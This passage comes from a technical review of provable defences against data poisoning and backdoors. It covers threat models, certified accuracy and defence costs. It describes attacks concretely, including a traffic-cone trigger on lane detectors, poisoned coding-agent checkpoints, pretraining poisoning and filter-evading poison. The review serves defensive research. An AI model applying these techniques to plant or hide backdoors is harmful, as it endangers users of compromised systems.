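# Provable and affordable defences against training-time attacks on AI systems

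## Training-time attacks, proofs of safety and what they cost

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can alter those examples or the training procedure has some control over what the model does. A training-time attack uses that control to make the model misbehave. In data poisoning, the form with the largest literature on proofs, the attacker can only add, remove or change training examples. For many defences, the only evidence is that they stopped the few attacks they were tested against. Others come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change a given prediction or property of the model. The threat model specifies what the attacker may change, how much of it, and what the attacker knows. Certificates take substantial resources to produce, and may still not cover the attack a defender faces.

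### How a poisoned example gets into a model

A neural network is a function $f(x, \theta)$ that turns an input $x$ into an output, and $\theta$ is a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training starts from more or less arbitrary parameters and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far the output on an example lies from the correct label $y$. At each step the training program draws a small batch of $m$ examples, works out in which direction the parameters would have to move to raise the loss fastest (the gradient), and moves them a little the opposite way. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, set out this step, which in simplified notation is

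$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_m}{m}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the $i$-th example of the batch, computed at the old parameters, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Nothing in this formula separates an honest example from a planted one. A poisoned example adds its own term to the sum and shifts the parameters slightly, and every later gradient then starts from the shifted position. Anyone who wants to prove a limit on the damage has to follow that disturbance through the whole of training, often thousands of steps.

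Lane detection in a self-driving car is a good running example. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned the training images of four lane-detection models so that each would misread the road near two traffic cones, one upright and one fallen over, placed close together in the adjacent lane near the boundary. Without the cones, the models were meant to work normally. With less than 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded about 96% of the time. In a physical trial, the vehicle drove across its lane and hit a bush at the roadside. The assumed attacker is a data vendor or annotation firm that doesn't control the training run or know which algorithm the car maker will use. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) argues that this kind of attack suits static scenes with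 a fixed viewpoint, which is a serious limit when the car is moving, and sets out to design attacks that survive changes of perspective and surroundings.

### The main kinds of attack

Attacks differ in what the attacker alters and in what the attacker wants, and most combinations are possible.

In label flipping, the attacker leaves the example alone and gives it a wrong label. Han and colleagues' simpler attack changes both, pasting the cones into an image and redrawing the lane boundary in the wrong direction. A person who inspected the image would see the mistake. Clean-label attacks avoid this by changing only the examples and keeping the labels correct. Han and colleagues' clean-label attack on the lane detector relies on developers shrinking images before training. They took a correctly annotated photo of a right-hand bend with no cones and altered it so slightly that it looked untouched.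 Shrinking turned it into a photo of a left-hand bend with cones, still carrying the right-hand annotation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls clean-label poisoning a realistic threat model because outsiders often supply data that somebody else labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file, and antivirus software labels it.

An attacker may want to degrade the whole model, which NIST calls availability poisoning. This does a lot of damage but is usually easy to notice, because ordinary accuracy figures fall. Targeted poisoning changes the predictions on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that such attacks leave no trace in the overall data distribution. They add that the usual averaging of success over random targets hides how much easier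 some inputs are to attack than others. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a certain pattern, called the trigger, such as the two cones.

An attacker can also leave the data alone and tamper with the training code or the finished parameters. These are still training-time attacks, but a proof of safety against poisoned examples does not cover them.

NIST acknowledges that poisoning is difficult to carry out in practice, and its list of documented cases is short. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than a day. Spammers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-sharing service VirusTotal until classifiers mislabelled that family. All of these systems kept learning from public input after release, so the attackers could watch the model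 and then poison its next update.

### What a certificate proves

Let $D$ be the training set, $M$ the training procedure, and $\mathcal{T}(D)$ the collection of all datasets into which the attacker could turn $D$. A certificate for a property $P$ is a proof that $P$ holds for the model $M(\tilde{D})$ for every $\tilde{D}$ in $\mathcal{T}(D)$. In the simplest threat models $\mathcal{T}(D)$ depends on a single number, the poisoning budget: the largest number of examples that the attacker can add, remove or change. (What budget is realistic is a separate matter, and a hard one.)

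A guarantee that starts from a clean $D$ can still help a defender who already holds the poisoned version, if the budget counts additions and removals alike. Distance is then the same in both directions, so a proof that covers every dataset within five changes of the one in hand also covers the clean one, provided that the attacker made no more than five changes.

A certification method is sound if every certificate it issues is true, given its assumptions. It is complete if it certifies every case that is safe. Methods that use random sampling are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

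Two numbers summarise the results. The certified radius of a prediction is the largest poisoning budget at which the method proves that the prediction won't change. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) defines certified accuracy this way.

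Suppose a simplified lane model sorts photos into "left bend", "straight" and "right bend". A developer tries it on ten photos and computes a certified radius for each:

| Photo | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Certified radius | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

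The model classifies 8 of the 10 photos correctly, so ordinary accuracy is 80%. At a budget of 5, photos 1 to 5 are both correct and certified, so certified accuracy is 50%. Photo 9 has a radius of 6 but does not count, because the proof guarantees only that the model will stay wrong about it. At a budget of 10, only photo 1 still counts, so certified accuracy is 10%. At a budget of 13, it is 0%, and the certificate is called vacuous because it is true but useless.

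The model's accuracy on these photos can't fall below 50%, because it gets photos 1 to 5 right whichever five examples the attacker poisons. Accuracy would fall to 50% only if a single set of five poisoned examples made the model get photos 6, 7 and 8 all wrong, and there may be no such set. The 50% also applies only to these ten photos. If none of them shows the two cones, the figure covers only ordinary roads, and a developer worried about cones has to test photos with cones in them or use a method that treats the trigger as part of the attack.

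### Why a sound method may miss safe cases

Photo 6 has a certified radius of 3. If the best known attack needs nine poisoned examples to change its label, the proof and the attack together show only that the true radius is from 3 to 8. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of certified defences against attacks on a finished model's inputs, that a missing certificate can mean that the input is unsafe or only that the method is too loose.

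A brute-force proof of safety would train a model on every dataset the attacker could produce and check each model. If the attacker flips exactly five labels in a set of 1,000 examples, each with one of two possible labels, there are about 8.25 trillion such datasets. At one second per training run, training on all of them would take roughly 260,000 years.

Most methods therefore use approximations that never certify an unsafe prediction but may fail to certify a safe one. Sosnin and colleagues compute a region of parameter values guaranteed to contain the outcome of every allowed training run, then bound the worst behaviour inside it. If that bound is acceptable, the certificate is valid. But the region also includes parameter values that no poisoned dataset would produce, and if some of those give unacceptable behaviour, a safe prediction goes uncertified. A region defined only by a lowest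 and highest value for each parameter is quick to compute but includes many of these unreachable values. Tighter regions certify more predictions but take longer to compute, and the most precise ones involve NP-hard optimisation problems, for which the running time of every known exact algorithm can explode in bad cases.

The same trade-off appears in older work on test-time attacks, where the attacker alters the input but not the training. Li and colleagues report that complete verification of a neural network is NP-complete even in this setting, and that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee certifying even a fixed fraction of the true robustness radius.

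Exact certificates are usually slower to compute than incomplete ones, but not always. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives an exact certificate against label flipping that can be computed in polynomial time. It is this fast because it covers only flipped labels and assumes infinitely wide networks, an idealisation whose training has a tractable mathematical description.

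### The case for proofs

Testing a defence against known attacks takes far fewer resources than proving it safe. But Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) argued in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so success against a known set is no evidence about the next one. That may be slightly too strong, since a defence that has survived serious attempts to break it is surely more likely to work than an untried one. Still, defences that have only been tested against known attacks have a bad record.

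The attacks that matter in testing a defence are adaptive ones, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it, and limited only by the threat model. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested filters that discard unusual-looking training examples this way. The filters had stopped every older attack they tried. To evade filters that discard points far from their neighbours, they placed the poisoned points close together. For the other filters, they searched for the most harmful points that the filter's rule would let through. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

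Later defences looked for poison in the model's internal representations, assuming that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters there. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirmed that this assumption held for a range of existing attacks, then built attacks that violate it. Draganov, Dur and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* (2026) described poisoned data that got past 11 defences that work on the data alone, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly circumvented 13 test-time defences.

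Despite knowing this, researchers still test defences unevenly. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. When they reran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, a large and varied image collection, only one kept the backdoors' success rate near zero without severely reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

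A sound certificate ends this contest between attackers and defenders because it covers every attack within the budget, including those nobody has thought of yet. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has read the proof.

### Attacks outside the threat model

Attackers can use methods outside the threat model that a certificate assumes. A certificate against label flipping does not cover the shrinking-image trick, however large its radius. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) poisoned malware detectors and tested several defences, including a vote among five models trained on separate parts of the data. None consistently removed the effect. Such a vote does have a certificate, but with five models it can cover at most two added examples, because three corrupted models are a majority. An attacker who adds more files than that can succeed even though the certificate is valid.

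A defence's assumptions can also fail when the attacker stays within the poisoning budget. Steinhardt and colleagues studied a classifier for handwritten ones and sevens, protected by a filter that discards examples far from the centre of their class. If the filter used the true centres, they could certify an error of at most 7%, even with 30% poisoned data. But a real defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. An attacker with the same 30% could shift those estimates and push the error to 40%.

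None of this makes uncertified defences better than certified ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting backdoored examples without assumptions is an ill-defined problem, so every backdoor defence relies on assumptions, whether or not its designers stated them. A certificate makes those assumptions explicit, so people can debate them before deploying the system.

### What a guarantee costs

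Guarantees have six kinds of drawback for defenders, and the later sections assess every method on all six. Some methods split the training set into disjoint parts, called shards. A base model is one of the models whose votes or averaged outputs form the defended prediction.

| Currency | What the defender pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Extra work to produce the model or the base models | At every retraining |
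| Computation for the certificate | Work spent on the proof itself | Per model or per prediction |
| Response time | Delay before each answer | At every use |
| Data per model | Examples that each base model has to do without | At every retraining |
| Accuracy | Correct answers lost even when nobody attacks | At every use |
| Assumptions | Conditions that must hold for the proof to apply | For as long as anyone relies on it |

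Defenders can often trade one drawback for another. Splitting 50,000 images into 250 shards and training a base model on each avoids any difficult analysis of training, but each model then learns from only 200 images, and all 250 have to run before the system can answer. A lane detector whose camera takes 30 frames a second would have to run all 250 within about 33 milliseconds to keep up. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, needs no shards, but NIST warns that it may lower accuracy.

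Published work makes it hard to compare what these defences require. Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences rarely report running time, and their own 2,798 successful test runs took more than 170 days of computing. The burden of meeting a defence's assumptions is even harder to measure. For example, the certificates of Sosnin and colleagues hold only if the order of the training data, the starting parameters and settings such as the learning rate are the same with and without the attack. A developer who controls the training run can fix all three, but a customer who buys a finished model has to trust the supplier to have done so.

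## Stating the attack that the guarantee must cover

A defender has to settle the threat model before comparing methods, because all six costs depend on it. Suppose one attacker can turn the training set $D$ into any dataset in $\mathcal{T}_1(D)$, and a stronger attacker can turn it into any dataset in a larger collection $\mathcal{T}_2(D)$ that contains $\mathcal{T}_1(D)$. A proof that covers $\mathcal{T}_2(D)$ also covers $\mathcal{T}_1(D)$, but the reverse doesn't hold. Assuming the stronger attacker is therefore the safe choice, but it usually has a drawback. Sometimes the certified accuracy is slightly lower, and sometimes no available method can give a certificate at all.

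### Whom the defender does not trust

In the mildest case, an outsider can add examples to a dataset but has no control over the training. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes tests of three ways to compromise AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. In one, the attacker contributes poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that developers trust. The developer still runs the training program, and so can split the data, add noise or limit the effect of each example. A certificate against poisoned data depends on the developer taking such steps.

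A supplier who trains the model is a much stronger attacker. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft account of attacks on coding agents, covers both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model's parameters). Either can let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a poisoned checkpoint can work. The attacker fine-tunes an open model for coding, hides a backdoor in it and publishes it for download. On two models, of 4 and 9 billion parameters, the trigger led to a harmful command in up to 96.2% of trials. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. After a short extra round of training on honest tasks, the smaller model scored 35.6% on a set of terminal tasks, compared with 31.0% for the clean original, which did not get the extra training. The researchers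 could also tie the backdoor to one configuration of one coding tool. The trigger then worked 95% of the time on the larger model in that configuration and never in a different tool, so a customer who tested the model only in the other tool would have missed the backdoor.

A poisoning budget gives no protection against a supplier like this, who may not need to poison any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a backdoor in a capable agent model. The technique requires no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). Syros and colleagues point out that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors, so a defender who distrusts the supplier must either repeat the training in-house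 or rely on weaker evidence.

### Which stage of training the attacker can reach

A language model learns in stages, each with its own data. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, where anyone can write. Fine-tuning uses a far smaller set of worked examples that teach the model to follow instructions or operate tools. Outside contractors often write these examples, and an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, although Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that researchers have studied this route less. Many developers then add preference data, in which a person or another model has marked the better of two answers.

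A guarantee that covers only the later stages of training can miss a backdoor planted during pretraining, because clean data in those stages may not remove it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model to act as an agent that runs commands in a terminal, using only clean data after pretraining. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. It was lower in the smaller models, at 51.9% and 13.1%.

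The 92.7% is the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled responses contained the malicious command. Counted per response, the attack's success rate was 50.9%, and it varied from 37% to 62% across three training runs. Hu and colleagues defend the 92.7% figure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a product with many users, but the 50.9% better reflects the risk in a single request.

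A defender can't learn much about a particular prompt from either figure. With a different trigger, a rare string that the attacker has to plant in the agent's input, 10.5% of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 responses, and 1.8% of individual responses contained it. If every prompt had carried the same risk, around 40% of them would have produced the command at least once, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts. Xu and colleagues' complaint about averages in targeted poisoning applies here too.

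A certificate for the fine-tuning stage alone would have been valid for this agent but would not have helped, because it would have proved only that tampering with the fine-tuning data could not change the agent's behaviour, which already included the backdoor.

Covering pretraining takes a lot of compute. In the same experiment, pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 graphics processors, or about 1,730 processor-hours. Fine-tuning took about 62 processor-hours and the preference stage about 3, so a developer could run the preference stage 500 times with roughly the compute needed to pretrain once. A defence that needs hundreds of models is therefore conceivable for the last stage, but almost no one could do hundreds of full pretraining runs.

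For preference data, though, a defender has little evidence for setting a budget. Souly and colleagues list several successful attacks on the stages after pretraining, and observe that studies of these attacks often report only the poisoned share and never examine how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data.

### What the attacker may do to an example

Some threat models limit how far the attacker can alter each example, for instance by letting each pixel's brightness change by at most 2%, while others allow any change. In the training step given earlier, each of the $m$ examples in a batch adds its gradient $g_i$ to a sum. The defender can often bound how much a small change to an example changes its gradient. But an arbitrary example may have an enormous gradient, and then a proof that tracks the parameters through training fails unless the training program limits the size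 of each gradient.

The usual limit is clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a chosen length $\kappa$ down to that length. If the attacker swaps $n$ of the $m$ examples, the average gradient in that step can then move by at most

$$\frac{2n\kappa}{m}$$

because the worst a swap can do is replace a gradient of length $\kappa$ with one of the same length that points the opposite way. (Any drift from earlier steps comes on top of this.) The defender pays for the bound in accuracy, since clipping also shrinks honest gradients, including those of rare examples from which the model has most to learn. Voting methods have no need of clipping for their proof. They write off any shard that contains a poisoned example, whatever the attacker put there.

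A limit on the attacker's changes must also apply to the data that the training program receives. In Han and colleagues' shrinking-image attack, limiting changes to the photo a human inspector sees doesn't limit changes to the photo that reaches the training program. For text, a small change is hard to define, because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Both Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues let the attacker write any text, which seems the only sensible assumption for data from the open web.

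The defender must also decide whether to assume the attacker can only add examples or can replace existing ones. A replacement is a removal plus an addition. In a vote over shards, the removal and the addition can fall in different shards, so 250 replacements may use up as much protection as 500 additions.

### Counting the poison

Much of the literature gives the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data, which can mislead, as Souly and colleagues showed. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the rest, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that amount. The backdoor was a simple one that was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked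 at every model size with 250, even though, at 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totalled about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the usual amount of training text for each model size, and shows how many such documents a 0.1% budget would allow.

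| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

A developer who keeps the budget at 0.1% when moving from the smallest model to the largest assumes that the attacker will write 22 times as much, for no obvious reason. Thinking that 0.00016% is too dilute to matter is the opposite mistake and a more dangerous one.

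The pattern held in fine-tuning. When the researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. However, an attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them landed in the same batch.

The evidence for the figure of 250 is narrow, however. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small by today's standards. Souly and colleagues did not check whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning used for real products. A second backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text.

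Behaviours that are more useful to an attacker seem to need more poisoned data. In one training run by Hu and colleagues with the rare-string trigger, 500,000 poisoned documents gave a 20% success rate (counting a success if any of 32 responses showed the behaviour), and 2,500 gave 1.4%. Syros and colleagues had about 2,400 clean recorded coding sessions in their fine-tuning set. With 240 poisoned sessions or fewer, the one attack they tried at such low doses never worked in unfamiliar code. With about 600, success rates across three attacks ranged from 33% to 63%, and with about 1,200, from 84% to 95%. Neither study contradicts the finding about counts, because neither held the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing the amount of clean data. The percentages of data poisoned in the two studies also can't be compared directly, because 0.1% of the pretraining text was about 100 million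 tokens, while 25% of the fine-tuning set was 600 sessions.

For a model pretrained on web text, 250 documents is a sensible minimum for the budget, because a guarantee that covers fewer leaves out an attack known to work. (A vote that tolerates 250 added documents needs at least 501 base models.) But the budget has to cover as much as an attacker can place, which may be more than the easiest known attack needs. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would be about 8 billion tokens, or 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining collection of three trillion tokens. I know of no reason to expect a useful certificate at that scale, so a defender who takes the estimate seriously has to cut the attacker's access, for instance by taking less text from sources that anyone can edit.

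### Choosing the unit

A count of poisoned data still needs a unit, because two attacks can differ greatly in documents but little in tokens. The smallest poisoned set that Hu and colleagues used had 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. But its documents were short, about 200 tokens each, so it came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the other set.

The proof must count alterations in the units that the attacker controls, but training software often divides data differently. Hu and colleagues' program packed text into sequences of 4,096 tokens. A certificate that tolerates ten altered sequences might cover changes to twenty short web pages but not to one long manual that spans more than ten sequences.

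A guarantee that limits the number of bad contributors is stronger than one that limits the number of bad records or documents, because it allows everything from one source to be bad. A certificate for $r$ records protects against a hostile contributor only if that contributor supplied at most $r$ records, and a data vendor may have supplied thousands. To count contributors, the defender must know where every record came from and keep each source's data together, which leaves fewer ways to divide the training set. Contributors' identities must also be hard to fake, because one person with fifty accounts on a site with free registration counts as fifty contributors toward the limit.

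### Whether the attacker also alters inputs after release

If the attacker can place a trigger in the model's inputs, the strictest guarantee requires the prediction to stay the same for every combination of a dataset $\tilde{D}$ in $\mathcal{T}(D)$ and an altered input $\tilde{x}$ in some set $B(x)$ around the original input $x$. The defender must also specify how large a trigger may be, and proofs that cover both kinds of change generally certify smaller budgets. A trigger such as two traffic cones in a road photo is a large change in pixels, so a set $B(x)$ of tiny alterations would not include it.

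A certificate that covers only poisoned data can still help if the system computes it for each live input. It then proves that a model trained on the clean data would have given the same answer to that input, trigger included. There is no particular reason to expect a model that never learned from the poison to react to the trigger. Computing these certificates slows responses, and the defender also needs a safe fallback for inputs that fail to get one, since an attacker could use the trigger just to make certificates fail.

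A trusted user's input can still trigger a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' 92.7% result, the trigger was a company's name in a file path. The user's own request supplied it, so the attacker didn't have to do anything after the model's release. The trigger worked equally well with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text. Part of its advantage over the planted string may come from the test prompts, which asked for set-up work. Fetching a script from the web is less out of place there than in the unrelated tasks used to test the planted string. Even so, a defender can't assume that triggers will look strange.

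### A threat model for a lane detector

Suppose a car maker trains the simplified lane model from earlier on 50,000 photos. It buys them from 25 annotation firms, 2,000 from each. Its threat model might look like this:

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trusted | The car maker's own staff, computers and training code. Training starts from random parameters, so no outside model comes in. |
| Not trusted | Any one of the 25 firms; the car maker doesn't know which. |
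| Stage | The single training run. |
| Allowed changes | Anything at all to the firm's own photos and labels, including leaving some out. |
| Unit and budget | One firm, which means up to 2,000 photos, or 4% of the data. |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything, including the defence and the way it divides the data. |
| Inputs after release | The attacker can put objects beside the road but can't touch the camera or its signal. |
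| Property to prove | On each frame, the model gives the answer that it would have given if the firm had been honest. |

Han and colleagues' attack needed less than 3% of the training data, here under 1,500 photos, so one firm could carry it out and the budget covers it. The choice of unit decides whether the car maker can afford a defence. With photos as the unit, a vote that tolerates 2,000 bad ones needs at least 4,001 base models, each trained on about 12 photos. With firms as the unit, the car maker can sort whole firms into three shards and train three models on 16,000 photos or more each. Whenever all three agree on a frame, cones or no cones, the answer has a certificate, because a single bad firm can corrupt only one of them. (The other two may still be wrong for ordinary reasons.)

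The weak point is now the assumption that an attacker controls only one unit. If two firms send their work to the same subcontractor, one attacker controls two units and the certificate no longer holds. The car maker has to check who actually does the labelling, which is tedious but much cheaper than training 4,001 models.

### Signs of a badly stated threat model

A common fault is to give a percentage without stating its base. Syros and colleagues give their highest poison rate as 50%, which they define relative to the clean sessions. They also added one extra clean session for every poisoned one, so the poison made up 25% of the training set. Anyone who copies the 50% into a threat model without the definition will overstate the poison's share by a factor of two. Giving the count, "1,200 sessions", avoids this ambiguity.

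Some developers set the attack budget according to what their defence can certify rather than what an attacker could do. If a developer certifies against 40 poisoned records because certified accuracy collapses at 41, the budget reflects the method's limits, and somebody still has to find out how many records an outsider could insert. Reviewers should also be wary of "imperceptible changes" without a figure, and of fine-tuning certificates with no stated source for the starting parameters.

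Reliance on secrecy is another bad sign. Syros and colleagues point out that anyone who runs a coding tool with their own model can read every prompt and tool description it sends, even when the tool is proprietary. A threat model that assumes the attacker doesn't know these things will probably fail soon after release.

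## Filtering the training data

The cheapest provable defences delete suspicious training examples and train a model on the rest. The developer pays for the filtering and one training run, or sometimes a few, and the finished model answers as quickly as an undefended one. The main drawback is that every proof depends on assumptions about what clean data look like, which a defender who holds only poisoned data can't easily check.

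The theory is most complete for estimating an average. This task is simpler than training a model, but the two are closely related because each training step averages the gradients of a batch.

### Estimating an average from poisoned data

Suppose the honest data are points in $d$ dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with an unknown centre and a variance of 1 in every direction. An attacker inspects the points and replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them with any points they choose. The defender has to estimate the centre, and the error is the distance between the estimate and the true centre.

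No method can reduce the guaranteed error below some constant times $\varepsilon$, however much data the defender collects. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that if two Gaussians have centres about $\varepsilon$ apart, the attacker can add a different poison to each and produce the same mixture. The defender then can't tell which centre is the true one.

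The ordinary average has no guarantee, because a single point placed far enough away can move it anywhere. In one dimension, the median has an error of only about $\varepsilon$. The median can be generalised to many dimensions in several ways, which differ greatly in quality and speed.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. It is fast, but every coordinate can be off by about $\varepsilon$, and over $d$ coordinates those errors combine to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The Tukey median considers every direction, not just the axes, and picks the point whose error in the worst direction is smallest. Its error is near the optimum of $\varepsilon$, but computing it is NP-hard in general. One known method matches this accuracy by checking a number of directions that grows like $2^d$. For a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale photo, $d$ is 10,000, and $2^{10{,}000}$ has more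 than 3,000 digits.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) solved this problem with a spectral filter, which runs in polynomial time and has an error of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, regardless of dimension. The table compares the methods when the attacker controls 5% of the data, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Computation | Error grows like | $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $d = 10{,}000$ |
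|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | Trivial | No limit | No limit |
| Coordinate-wise median | Fast | $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ | 5 |
| Tukey median | NP-hard in general | $\varepsilon$ | 0.05 |
| Spectral filter | Polynomial | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ | 0.09 |

If two classes of such points have centres 4 apart, a classifier that uses the true centres gets about 98% of cases right. An error of 5 could move the estimated centre of one class past the centre of the other, whereas an error of 0.09 would hardly matter.

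### How the spectral filter works

In 10,000 dimensions, a clean data point differs from the mean by about 1 in each dimension, so it lies about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ from the mean. If the attacker puts 5% of the points at distance 100, all in the same direction, the mean shifts by $0.05 \times 100 = 5$. The poisoned points are no farther out than the clean ones, so a filter that checks only each point's distance can't remove them without removing clean points as well.

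As a group, though, they are conspicuous. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points shifts the average by $\delta$ in some direction, those points must lie about $\delta/\varepsilon$ out in that direction, on average. They therefore add at least

$$\varepsilon \cdot \left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance in that direction. In the example this is $5^2/0.05 = 500$, where honest data have a variance of 1.

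Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, give the procedure in a form that a programmer can use:

1. Compute the average of the current points and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, stop and return the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the average in that direction, and find a cut-off beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian would put there.
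4. Delete the points beyond the cut-off and go back to step 1.

The filter deletes some clean points too, but for Gaussian data the proof shows that more than two-thirds of the points deleted in each round are poisoned, so the data get cleaner every time. The filter also misses some poisoned points. If the attacker scatters poisoned points in random directions, they may be impossible to tell from clean ones, but their effects on the average mostly cancel out.

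The factor $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ arises because an attacker can hide some poison from step 2. The attacker can delete the most extreme honest points in some direction, which lowers the variance there by about $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or 0.15 in the example. Poison can then add 0.15 without making the total variance look abnormal. Setting $\delta^2/0.05 = 0.15$ gives a shift of 0.09, the figure in the table.

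### Whether an efficient method could do better

Ignoring constant factors, the filter's error is 1.7 times that of the Tukey median when 5% of the points are poisoned ($\varepsilon = 0.05$), and 3.7 times when one in a million is. The gap is modest, but there is good evidence that no efficient algorithm can close it.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, proved this for statistical query algorithms, which can request averages over the data but can't examine single examples. Most known techniques, including the spectral filter, can work this way. Any such algorithm that substantially beats $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ needs more than polynomial time. Their proof uses distributions that are exactly Gaussian in every direction except one, and in that direction match a Gaussian's mean, variance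 and several higher moments. A high-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and testing one reveals almost nothing about the others.

Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024), in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, found a similar barrier for sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family that solves a series of increasingly large optimisation problems. They also mention an exception, which is a reason for some caution. If the distribution in the hidden direction takes only discrete values, a method outside this family finds the direction quickly, although it fails when a little noise is added.

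These theorems rule out broad classes of algorithms, but not every algorithm. *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) notes that almost all known lower bounds in robust statistics have this limitation, and *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) states the general claim as a conjecture. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) reports that the error of efficient algorithms was still $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$.

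The threat model also matters here. If the attacker can only add points and chooses them without seeing the honest ones, a polynomial-time method achieves an error of order $\varepsilon$. An outsider who submits records to a database they can't read or edit might fit this model.

### What the filter needs from clean data

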